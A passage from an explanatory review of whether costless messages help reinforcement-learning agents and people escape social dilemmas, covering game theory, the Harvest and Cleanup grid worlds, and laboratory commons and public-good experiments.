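# Whether communication resolves social dilemmas among reinforcement-learning agents in simulated economies

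## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what a costless message can change

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins are common examples. Each user does better by taking a little more, but the stock runs down when they all do. In decades of small-scale experiments, psychologists and economists have found fairly consistently that people cooperate more in such situations when they can talk first. More recently, computer scientists have built simulated worlds inhabited by software agents that learn from reward. Some of these worlds are small economies with trade, construction and taxes, and some of the agents can send one another messages. Whether the messages help the agents out of a social dilemma depends a good deal on the game, because non-binding messages can change behaviour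 in some games but should have no effect in others.

### Dilemmas and coordination problems

Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, takes a two-part definition of the social dilemma from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by defecting (acting selfishly) than by cooperating; yet universal cooperation leaves every player better off than universal defection. The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell:

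| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **A defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B cooperates, A gets 12 points by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets four more points by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If each player maximizes their own payoff, both defect and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by cooperating.

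In larger groups, the problem takes two main forms. One is the public good, which is costly to provide and benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute. In the standard experiment, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, and divides the result equally among all players. With four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of two, each token contributed returns only half a token to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 40 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each finishes with 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider finishes with 50 and the others with 30.

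A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can harvest, and each unit one user takes is lost to the others. The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of such a stock when its users harvest more than it can bear. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) describe how a harvester gets the whole gain from one more unit but bears only a share of the damage to the stock, so a single user who holds back gives up the harvest and does little to protect the stock. Agranov's survey notes that the best outcome for the group is full contribution in a public-good game but an intermediate level of harvesting in a common-pool game, since an unharvested resource benefits nobody. Users of a commons therefore have more to settle than contributors to a public good, because they have to decide both how much to take and who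 takes it.

In a coordination problem, by contrast, the parties gain by matching their actions, and nobody gains by deviating once they match. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of two colleagues who would like to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and one poor one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the poor one, and zero or less if they miss each other. Either colleague can solve the problem by telling the other where they are going.

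Some coordination problems carry a risk, and the best known of these is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch hare alone:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching alone, and so is both hunting hare. Moving from the hare equilibrium to the better stag equilibrium is hard because a hunter who guesses wrong about the other loses seven points.

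Machine-learning researchers often define social dilemmas more broadly. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. They count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma above has both, since 12 > 8 and 4 > 0. The stag hunt has only fear, since 7 > 0 but 8 < 9. It still counts as a social dilemma under this definition, whereas Agranov classes it separately, among games with several equilibria. The narrower definition is better for studying communication, because players who agree to hunt stag have a reason to keep the agreement if they expect each other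 to keep it, while players who agree to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma have no such reason.

Both games are mixed-motive: the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The colleagues looking for dinner have no conflict at all.

### How agents learn beside other learners

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the world. In *SocialJax*, a suite of test games (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the agent observes a window of 11 by 11 grid squares. The agent's policy, here usually a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each available action, such as stepping forward or turning, and the agent draws an action from those probabilities. All the agents' actions together change the world, and each agent then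 gets its own reward, such as one point for an apple. Training aims at a high discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After a stretch of play, the learning algorithm takes each action and compares the return that followed it with the return the agent could have expected from that position. The difference is the advantage, A. The algorithm then moves the network's parameters θ by

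Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gave to action a after observation o, ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α is a small step size. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. Suppose an agent keeps one adjustable score for harvesting and one for waiting, and currently does each half the time. Harvesting brings a return 3 above expectation, and α is 0.1. The update raises the score for harvesting by 0.15 and lowers the score for waiting by as much, and the chance of harvesting next time goes from 50 to about 57 per cent. Thousands of such nudges make a policy.

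Guo and colleagues train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Perolat and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues instead use deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each action and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Both methods update an agent using only its own reward. Eating an apple raises that agent's return at once, but it also means fewer apples grow, which later lowers the returns of everybody in the neighbourhood.

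Learning also becomes harder when several agents learn in the same world, because each treats the others as part of its surroundings, and those surroundings change as the others learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, explains that a single agent faces an ordinary learning problem with a stable best answer when the other agents' policies stay fixed. This is no longer true when all the agents update at once, and the guarantees that hold for a lone learner no longer apply. An agent can adapt well to its neighbours' earlier behaviour and do worse as a result, as happens in the first of the two games that recur most often in this research.

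### Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest is a grid world with patches of apples. An agent that moves onto an apple eats it and earns a reward. New apples grow in empty squares, faster where more uneaten apples are nearby, but a patch with no apples left stays empty until the episode ends. The group does best if agents eat only some of the apples in each patch and leave enough for it to regrow, but each agent can earn more in the short run by eating whichever apple is closest.

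Perolat and colleagues, who introduced the game in this form, first trained one agent alone. It learned to harvest nearly optimally without exhausting the apples, suggesting that the learning algorithm can handle the slow regrowth. They then trained twelve agents together. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate what they came across and left the stock healthy. As they became better at finding apples, the stock collapsed, at worst about halfway through each episode, and they collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random.

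After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered. The agents in this version could fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps, and they had begun to use it on each other. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apple patches grew back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. The experiment had no communication channel.

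In Cleanup, the same fruit is a public good. Apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean, and pollution keeps building up there. An agent earns nothing while it cleans the river, but any agent can collect the apples that result, even one that never left the orchard.

Guo and colleagues found that selfish learning greatly reduces returns in these games. They trained the same kind of agent twice, once with each agent keeping its own reward and once with a common reward, in which every agent receives the total earned by all. In the open-map version of Harvest, the return was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with the common reward. In Cleanup, it was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward, because selfish learners did not keep the river clean enough to harvest any meaningful amount. The common-reward return is a useful benchmark, but agents can exceed it. When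 agents in Cleanup gave a co-player's point half the weight of their own, the return reached 1,780, probably because an agent learns more easily which of its actions earned reward if its own reward stands out from the total.

No single action in a grid world counts as defecting, so Leibo and colleagues test whether a game is a social dilemma by applying "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. The experimenter sorts trained policies into cooperative and defecting ones, has them play each other, and checks whether the average returns satisfy the inequalities above. Guo and colleagues did this for groups. They mixed cooperators trained with a common reward and defectors trained with individual rewards in varying proportions, then averaged the payoffs over 30 episodes. In Cleanup, where apples grow only once at least three agents clean the river, they found greed, meaning that an agent earns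 more by staying in the orchard when enough others are cleaning.

Agents in Harvest had a reason to defect out of fear. An agent did better by cooperating if all its co-players cooperated, but better by defecting if some of them defected, and on the open map a single defector could do severe damage. These payoffs are closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma. This evidence is not enough to classify Harvest as a coordination problem, however, because the comparison covers only two kinds of policy. The defectors tended to eat the last apple in a patch, which hurts them too. Neither group included agents that spared the last apples but otherwise took more than their share. Perolat and colleagues regard taking more as typically the dominant choice in problems of this kind. Still, if the fear pattern holds, a believable promise of restraint has a better chance of changing behaviour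 in Harvest than in Cleanup.

### Cheap talk in the prisoner's dilemma

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and do not directly change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin point out that these messages can still affect what both players earn, because a listener may act on them.

They propose two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry out the plan. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The colleague who announces a restaurant passes both tests, because she will have company there if her friend believes her, and she has no reason to send her friend somewhere she isn't going.

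In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. If B believes it, B chooses between 8 and 12 and defects. If A expects B to believe it and cooperate in return, A faces the same choice and also defects. A also wants B to cooperate whatever A intends to do, because B's cooperation is worth eight points to A in either row of the table. Defection remains the best move after any message or exchange of messages. If talk does raise cooperation in a single round of this game, the cause must be something outside the table, such as a dislike of breaking promises. People may well have that dislike, but a reinforcement learner has it only if a designer puts it into the reward.

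Repetition changes the analysis. Suppose the same two players meet again and again, each can see what the other did, and both discount the future by γ per round. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects once, and defects forever after. Against it, steady cooperation earns 8 in every round, or 8/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects takes 12 now and 4 in every later round, which comes to 12 + 4γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

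8/(1 − γ) ≥ 12 + 4γ/(1 − γ), that is, when γ ≥ (12 − 8)/(12 − 4) = 0.5.

At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 13.3 and defecting 14.7; at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 18. Garrido-Merchán gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P) and concludes that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold and learned nothing about the algorithm. The threshold also depends on how defection is punished. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger sustains cooperation from γ = 0.5, but tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and so forgives after one round, needs γ of at least two thirds.

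Discount factors in simulations, such as the 0.99 used by Leibo and colleagues, are well above this threshold, but they apply per time step, and a time step in a grid world is a single move. If a hundred steps pass before the others notice an overharvester and retaliate, the retaliation is weighted by 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The matrix-game threshold is only a rough guide to such worlds, but agents with high discount factors may still not be patient enough for delayed retaliation to deter them.

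In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that cannot remember the last round cannot punish defection, so they can sustain only mutual defection. Memory and patience make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, and the folk theorem implies that with enough patience almost any division of the gains can also be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it to.

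Communication can help here because the players now have a choice of equilibria and can name one, but a proposal may not be fully credible. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that could raise profits by both restricting output, with a return to competition if either cheats. The proposal is self-committing, because a firm's best reply to a rival that sticks to it is to stick to it too. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that means to cheat would also like its rival to restrict output for a while. With the payoffs above, the cheat gets 12 in the first round instead of 4. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law nonetheless forbids competitors to hold such conversations, and that experiments generally support lawmakers' worry that talking helps firms collude.

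### Talk in the stag hunt

Messages can more easily bring about cooperation in the stag hunt. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is at least 7/8. Without communication, few hunters would be that confident, and both may hunt hare. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, both become confident enough to hunt stag, the speaker because he expects the listener to do so.

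The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the listener should not believe an announcement of "stag". In the table, a player who has decided on hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts hare, and so also gains by announcing "stag". Since both kinds of player send the same message, it carries no information about the sender's plan. The message is self-committing but not self-signaling. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, traces the disagreement between Aumann and the economist Joseph Farrell to this distinction. Farrell required only that a statement be self-committing, while Aumann required both properties.

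Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but doubted his conclusion; they suspected that talk would do a lot to help the hunters coordinate. The payoffs support their view, because a speaker who expects to be believed earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare, and so loses a point by deceiving a trusting partner. The hare hunter in Aumann's argument has decided before speaking that the message will not work. Farrell had similarly observed that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses the move before the message, but much less clear if the message comes first.

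Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on people in Barcelona. In each pair, one player marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Across three versions of the stag hunt, one of them with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players hunted stag 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without slips. When senders had to choose their move before writing the slip, both hunted stag 38 per cent of the time, though some groups did so almost always and others almost never. Aumann's objection therefore fails as a prediction about people when the message comes first, and the results support Farrell's remark about the order.

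Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips. Senders announced cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of all moves were cooperative, and both players cooperated in 2 of 90 rounds. The experiment had no version without slips, but cooperation was so rare that the slips can have added very little. Duffy and Feltovich, in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared cheap talk with a record of the opponent's previous move across three games. Their result was compatible with this, since talk was more effective where the payoffs made messages credible and the record was more effective where they did not.

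Who speaks also matters. In an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton that Charness discusses, both hunters sent messages at once. They announced stag 81 per cent of the time and hunted it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, modelled inexperienced players who reason only a few steps ahead about one another. They found that in simple symmetric games, one-way messages never reduce coordination on an equilibrium but sometimes lower average payoffs, while two-way messages raise payoffs further in some games and do harm in others. Two-way messages can do harm when players disagree about what to coordinate on. If two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match, they learn nothing new when each announces a favourite.

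None of this carries over to learning agents without an extra assumption. The people in Barcelona could read the slip, so they knew what it meant before the first round and could wonder why the other player had marked it that way. A trained policy also fixes the message and the later move together, so it is hard to say which side of Farrell's distinction such a policy falls on.

### Private information and the babbling equilibrium

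Messages can also convey facts that only the speaker knows, such as how many apples remain in a distant patch of a commons. Here too, their credibility depends on whether the speaker gains by lying. Farrell and Rabin imagine an employer with a demanding job and an easy one, and a candidate who knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her ability, she tells the truth and the employer can rely on it. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

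Between these extremes, messages can convey only coarse information. In a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the speaker observes a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed bias b. In equilibrium, the speaker can credibly report only which of N intervals contains the number, and N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, in which case the speaker can convey nothing. A richer vocabulary does not help, because the limit comes from the conflict of interest. An agent that profits from its neighbours' restraint has a similar motive to understate how many apples it has seen.

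Communication can fail even when agents have no conflict of interest. Suppose a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each equally likely, and a receiver must choose the matching action. Both get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without messages they average 0.5, and with two symbols and a shared code they get 1. But there is another equilibrium, in which the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the symbols carry no information and the receiver doesn't respond to them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one.

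Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd as an account of people who share a language, since the listener would have to treat plain words as meaningless sounds. Learning agents do start out this way, because their symbols have no meaning before training, and the update rule does little to help them develop one. No term in the reward depends on the message, so the sender's update can distinguish a good message from a bad one only through what the receiver does next. But a receiver that has so far received only noise learns to ignore messages. Garrido-Merchán regards agents that finish training without using their channel as having settled into one equilibrium of the game, not as having failed to learn. They need some device that steers them towards another equilibrium, and a bigger channel does not do that. In practice, learned channels do often end up unused.

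The code is also arbitrary. Symbol 1 can stand for state A as well as symbol 2 can, so pairs of agents that trained separately often cannot understand each other. Agreeing on a code is therefore a coordination problem, which agents may have to solve before they can use messages to solve harder problems. Agents that share a code may still overharvest.

### When communication resolves a dilemma

Agranov measures the effect of communication by comparing experiments that differ only in whether participants can communicate. The same comparison suits learning agents. In a game where selfish play is tempting, communication resolves the dilemma only if the same agents do better with a communication channel than without one.

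The last condition excludes much work on emergent language because the agents share a common reward and so have no reason to exploit each other. A code that helps them is evidence about coordination, not about social dilemmas. An experimenter can check for temptation by replacing one cooperative policy with a selfish one and seeing whether the selfish policy earns more.

Garrido-Merchán argues that the cooperation rate in a repeated dilemma reflects the agents' memory, discount factor and access to shared random signals at least as much as their learning algorithm, so a comparison of the same agents with and without a channel has to hold all of these fixed. Even then, the channel can give a memory to a policy that had none if the messages happen to record past moves. The comparison also needs several seeds, the random starting points of training runs, because the result of a single run could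 be luck.

When a group recovers from a collapse while its members exchange messages, the messages may not be the cause. In the Harvest experiment of Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents recovered without a communication channel, by knocking one another out of the game. Harvest and violence rose together during that recovery, which is a reason to look beyond the total harvest. The researchers also measured how equally the agents shared the apples, how late in the episode apples were still there to collect, and how much of the time agents spent out of play.

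## What people achieve by talking in commons experiments

People who harvest a shared resource run it down when they cannot talk, and collect much more when they can. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010, *Science*) showed this in a game that closely resembles Harvest. Co-author Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist known for her work on how communities manage fisheries, forests and pastures.

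### Harvesting a shared grid

Each group of five shared a 29-by-29 grid on their computers. Participants moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens worth two cents each. A period lasted four minutes and began with 210 tokens on the grid. New tokens grew next to existing ones, so a group that held back could expect to collect up to about 665. A group that collected everything at once got little more than the original 210 and had nothing left to collect for the rest of the period.

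*The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) gives the regrowth rule for a grid of the same size. Every second, an empty cell with n of its eight neighbours occupied produces a token with probability 0.01 × n/8. If tokens cover a share d of the 841 cells at random, the grid produces about 8.4 × d(1 − d) tokens a second. That is 1.6 at the starting density of one quarter, 2.1 at one half and 0.4 at one twentieth. The best plan is therefore to let the tokens fill half the grid, keep them at that level for most of the period, and collect everything just before it ends.

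The experiment had 165 participants in 33 groups, and each group played six periods. In three consecutive periods, depending on the treatment, the group could chat by text before harvesting, fine one another while harvesting, or do both. In the other three it could do neither. Those three periods came first in half of the treatments and last in the other half. A fine cost the person who imposed it one token and took two from the target.

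Groups that started without chat or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. The learning agents in Harvest similarly did more damage once they became good at finding apples.

Chat slowed the harvest and raised earnings. In a regression over all 198 periods, Janssen et al. estimate that chat just before a period added about 92 tokens to a group's harvest, from a base of about 298. Having had chat in the first three periods added about 121. Groups that started with chat did not earn significantly less after they lost it. Janssen, Tyson and Lee later repeated the silent-then-chat sequence with five new groups, which averaged 271 tokens in the silent periods and 480 in the periods with chat. In the last period they reached 520, or 78 per cent of the estimated maximum.

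Fines alone did not help. Groups that gained the power to fine after three silent periods used it about three times a period, and their earnings fell. The fines may not fully explain the drop, since three of them destroy only nine tokens, including fees, and harvests were already falling from one silent period to the next. In the regression, the effect of fines on the gross harvest is close to zero (4 tokens, standard error 22).

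Janssen et al. suggest that a fine is hard to interpret without an explanation, because it could be a complaint about how fast, where or how much somebody harvests. People who had paid a fine slowed down afterwards if their group could chat, but otherwise behaved like everybody else. Fines also seem to have damaged agreements. Groups that had both chat and fines earned less once they lost both, but only if they had fined anyone. A fine only takes tokens that people have already collected, whereas the beam in Harvest stops them from harvesting.

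The chat may have taught people how to harvest the grid well, or assured them that the others would hold back too. The experiment can't separate these effects because no group learned the best strategy without also being able to discuss it.

### What groups settle by talking

Participants used the chat mainly to plan when and where to harvest. Many groups agreed to harvest no tokens for a set time. In *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2021) recorded such agreements more systematically in a slightly smaller version of the game. They had 41 groups of four play three periods without chat, three with it and three without it again. The groups destroyed the resource in the first phase, and most made their own rules as soon as they could talk. Thirty-two groups (78 per cent) divided the grid into private plots, ten agreed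 to delay the harvest, and eight agreed to harvest in a checkerboard pattern, which leaves tokens next to every gap. Most groups combined several of these rules.

Private plots remove much of the temptation to overharvest. Anyone who strips their own plot loses future tokens and does little harm to the neighbours, so restraint is in each person's interest as long as everyone stays on their own plot. People are still tempted to harvest from other plots, but everyone can see them do it. Janssen, Tyson and Lee compare this to the lobster fishery in Maine, where fishers have permanent spots in a bay and can challenge the owner of any stranger's pot they find in their territory. An agreement on plots is not binding, but it makes the group's situation somewhat less of a social dilemma and more of a coordination problem.

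People will give up earnings to talk. Janssen, Tyson and Lee let some groups chat only during the harvest, so anyone typing a message had to stop collecting tokens. These groups still did better with chat than without it, but they gained significantly less than groups that could chat before the harvest.

The results on communication agree with those of the first laboratory experiments on common-pool resources, which Ostrom ran with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner and published in 1992. The resource had no spatial layout and did not regrow, and participants decided each round how much to harvest. According to Janssen et al., people who decided alone and anonymously overharvested substantially, and a face-to-face discussion made a very large difference even though the harvests stayed anonymous. Some groups still had trouble reaching an agreement.

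Older results on fines were more favourable. In the 1992 experiments, fines raised the gross harvest but cost more than they brought in, except when the group could talk and decide for itself whether to have fines and how large to make them. Bochet and Putterman (2009), among others, also found net gains from combining talk with punishment in public-good games.

### How large the effect is

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes from experiments on communication and found an average d of 1.01. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. Suppose people who cannot talk contribute 8 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A d of 1.01 then means that people who can talk contribute about 13 on average. If the results follow a bell curve,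 about 84 per cent of the people who cannot talk contribute less than the average person who can. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 a large effect.

The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). It was also larger in bigger groups. In repeated games, it made no significant difference whether people talked before the first round or between rounds.

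In a 1996 experiment with the same kind of commons game as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's, electronic messages worked far less well than meetings, partly because participants wrote over one another instead of reading and replying. The gap between speech and writing may have narrowed since. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015), in *Facebook-to-Facebook*, gave groups of four American students ten minutes to talk in person, in a Facebook group or in an anonymous text chat. The students said much more in person, but all three media raised contributions to a public good equally. Abatayo and colleagues think this is because the students had grown up with text messages. The large gains in the token game also came from typed chat, so people evidently do not need to see or hear each other.

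### Which messages do the work

People need to exchange more than numbers for communication to help them cooperate. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reviews several public-good experiments in which participants could only announce how much they intended to contribute. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) found no benefit from such announcements, and Wilson and Sell (1997) found that groups using them contributed less than groups with no communication. But when Bochet, Page and Putterman gave participants an anonymous chat room, it worked almost as well as a face-to-face meeting. About a quarter of the substantive messages discussed which strategy was best, and most of the others were commitments to follow it.

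Message counts cannot show which of these messages raised cooperation, because groups that would have cooperated anyway may send certain messages more often. Koessler, Ortiz-Riomalo and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring Communication Effectively*, tested the components of communication directly. They had 560 people in 140 groups of four play ten rounds of a public-good game. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, and a group could contribute at most 80 tokens. Each group then received one of seven treatments and played ten more rounds.

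| Between the two stages, the group received | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 30 | −10% |
| An explanation of why contributions tend to decline | 41 | 45 | +10% |
| The payoffs from three strategies | 31 | 39 | +23% |
| Strategies and a vote on them | 33 | 53 | +57% |
| Explanation, strategies and a vote | 42 | 70 | +66% |
| All of these and a chance to promise | 34 | 68 | +98% |
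| Ten minutes of free chat | 31 | 75 | +143% |

Information alone, whether the explanation or the strategies, had no statistically reliable effect once Koessler and colleagues allowed for the groups' earlier contributions. The vote increased cooperation, although it was not binding. Members learned from it what the others wanted to do, which matters a good deal to the many people who cooperate only if others do. The experimenters also hinted at the choice they wanted, because they made any group that did not unanimously choose full contribution vote again.

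Participants made a promise by typing out a pledge to contribute all 20 points in every remaining round. They could do so only if most members of their group had voted for full contribution. The pledge's separate effect is uncertain because the difference between the treatments with and without it was not reliable after the same adjustment. The full set of ingredients worked nearly as well as free chat, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

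These results bear on the question the token game left open. In a public-good game, at least, telling people what is best for the group does not work as well as letting them agree on it. A growing resource is harder to understand, so a good plan may help more there, even without an agreement.

### Splitting the gain in a single prisoner's dilemma

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) separated the causes further by having pairs of people in Amsterdam play a prisoner's dilemma only once. The payoffs matched those in the earlier example, so talk should have made no difference to players who cared only about their own payoffs.

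All pairs met in person, but in four different ways. In the condition without promises, participants could talk about anything, including the game, but could not say anything that their choice of move could turn into a lie.

| How the pair met | Participants who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds in silence, after choosing | 21% | 4% |
| Ten seconds in silence, before choosing | 24% | 8% |
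| Two minutes of talk without promises, before choosing | 43% | 22% |
| Two minutes of free talk, before choosing | 77% | 68% |

Seeing the other person did not reliably change cooperation. Compared with the baseline, talk without promises doubled cooperation, and unrestricted talk raised it by 56 percentage points. Sally's 1995 meta-analysis and Balliet's work put the average gain from talking face to face at about 40 percentage points.

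He and colleagues attribute the gain to commitment, meaning that people dislike breaking promises, and type recognition, meaning that people work out whether their partner is likely to cooperate and act accordingly. To separate the two, the researchers asked participants how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. In the three conditions without promises, people with the same belief cooperated at about the same rate, and people who thought their partner was more likely to cooperate did so more often themselves. The researchers applied this relationship to the beliefs of people who had talked freely, and predicted that 62.4 per cent would have cooperated if they had not felt bound by promises. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. The researchers attribute that difference, about 26 per cent of the 56-point gain, to commitment and the remaining 74 per cent to type recognition.

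The split understates how much promises matter. Cooperation rose by 22 points when people could talk without promising and by another 34 when they could also promise, so most of the gain depended on promises. Much of that gain counts as type recognition because a promise makes the listener more optimistic and so more willing to cooperate. That works only because people mostly keep their word. Of the 74 participants who talked freely, 61 made some kind of promise to cooperate, and 54 of those kept it. Only three of the other 13 cooperated.

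The method also assumes that beliefs cause choices. Participants reported their beliefs after choosing, so some defectors may have justified themselves by claiming they expected their partners to defect. Still, the beliefs contained real information about partners' choices. After free talk, people rated partners who cooperated 37 points higher than partners who defected. The gap was 16 points after talk without promises, and close to zero after a silent meeting.

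In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, announcing cooperation by marking a slip of paper had almost no effect. Like a promise made in conversation, the mark states an intended move without binding the player. But conversation gives the listener more to judge by, and it probably makes the speaker feel more obliged to follow through. The slips resemble the numerical announcements that also had little effect in public-good games.

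It is less clear that making a promise causes people to cooperate. Ismayilov and Potters (2014) ran an experiment with a different game, in which participants tended to keep written promises even when they knew the other player had never received them. Participants who exchanged irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy, so Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, and that the promises themselves change little. But participants in the Amsterdam experiment cooperated much more when they could make promises than when they could not, which suggests that promises have some effect on either the people who make them or those who hear them.

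### Whether the content matters

Some researchers have concluded that the act of talking matters more than what people say. Dizaji (2024) states in the introduction to *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* that "the essence of communication" does more for cooperation than its content, citing *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2023 preprint by Hertz, Koster and colleagues. Dizaji's paper extended a simulated economy, the AI-Economist, so that learning agents could build together if they used the same names for materials.

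In the version of *Beyond the Matrix* accepted for publication in 2024, Hertz and colleagues make the narrower claim that the nature of communication, such as whether it is constructive, seems to matter more than its specific content. This does not imply that any conversation would work, since constructive talk still has to be about something. They add that nobody has a conclusive explanation of why talk works in commons experiments.

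DeCaro and colleagues sorted the groups' messages into 28 topics and found that the number of messages on each had little to do with how well a group did. They suspect a ceiling effect, in which nearly all the groups discussed the important points and arrived at similar plans, leaving little variation to explain the results. The number of members who had explicitly backed the group's decisions better predicted cooperation after the chat ended. This measure also depends on what people said, and it fits the effect of voting in Koessler and colleagues' experiment.

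A more direct test is to have people discuss an unrelated topic. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, 35 per cent of participants cooperated after doing so, compared with 27 per cent of those who had no discussion, but the researchers did not regard this as a real effect. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, where talk about the task raised cooperation and unrelated talk did not.

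In an experiment with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, Hoenow and Pourviseh found that people contributed more in a public-good game after talking about an unrelated topic, mainly in groups whose members were not already close. They contributed still more after discussing the game itself. The groups given an unrelated topic discussed it before they knew that a game would follow. Earlier experimenters had often explained the dilemma first and then forbidden people to mention it, which may have made the conversation awkward.

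Contact alone can therefore increase cooperation, at least among people who are not close. But in each of these experiments, people cooperated more after discussing the dilemma than after discussing something else, so there is little support for the claim that what people discuss is secondary.

The Namibian results also fit poorly with type recognition. Talking barely changed what villagers expected the others to contribute, perhaps because they already knew one another. It did improve their understanding of the game, but this did not explain the higher contributions. Hoenow and Pourviseh think a norm of keeping commitments may be the reason.

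### How talk changes what people do

Four mechanisms have reasonable support, and they can operate together. One of them, planning, requires a common language and some understanding of the resource. The other three also depend on dispositions that people bring to the laboratory. A sense of belonging to a group may be a fifth mechanism, given the effect of unrelated talk in Namibia, but the evidence is mixed.

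- Planning: people work out what would be best for the group and settle who does what, as they did when they divided the grid into plots. Talk is especially useful when nobody knows the game yet. Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues, in *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, had 127 pairs play 40 rounds of a stag hunt without telling them the payoffs. Pairs became better at hunting stag together only if they could communicate.
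- Recognising cooperators: many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and a conversation helps them judge whether they can. This should be harder in a large group, where there are more people to judge. Balliet nevertheless found a stronger effect of communication in larger groups, so type recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.
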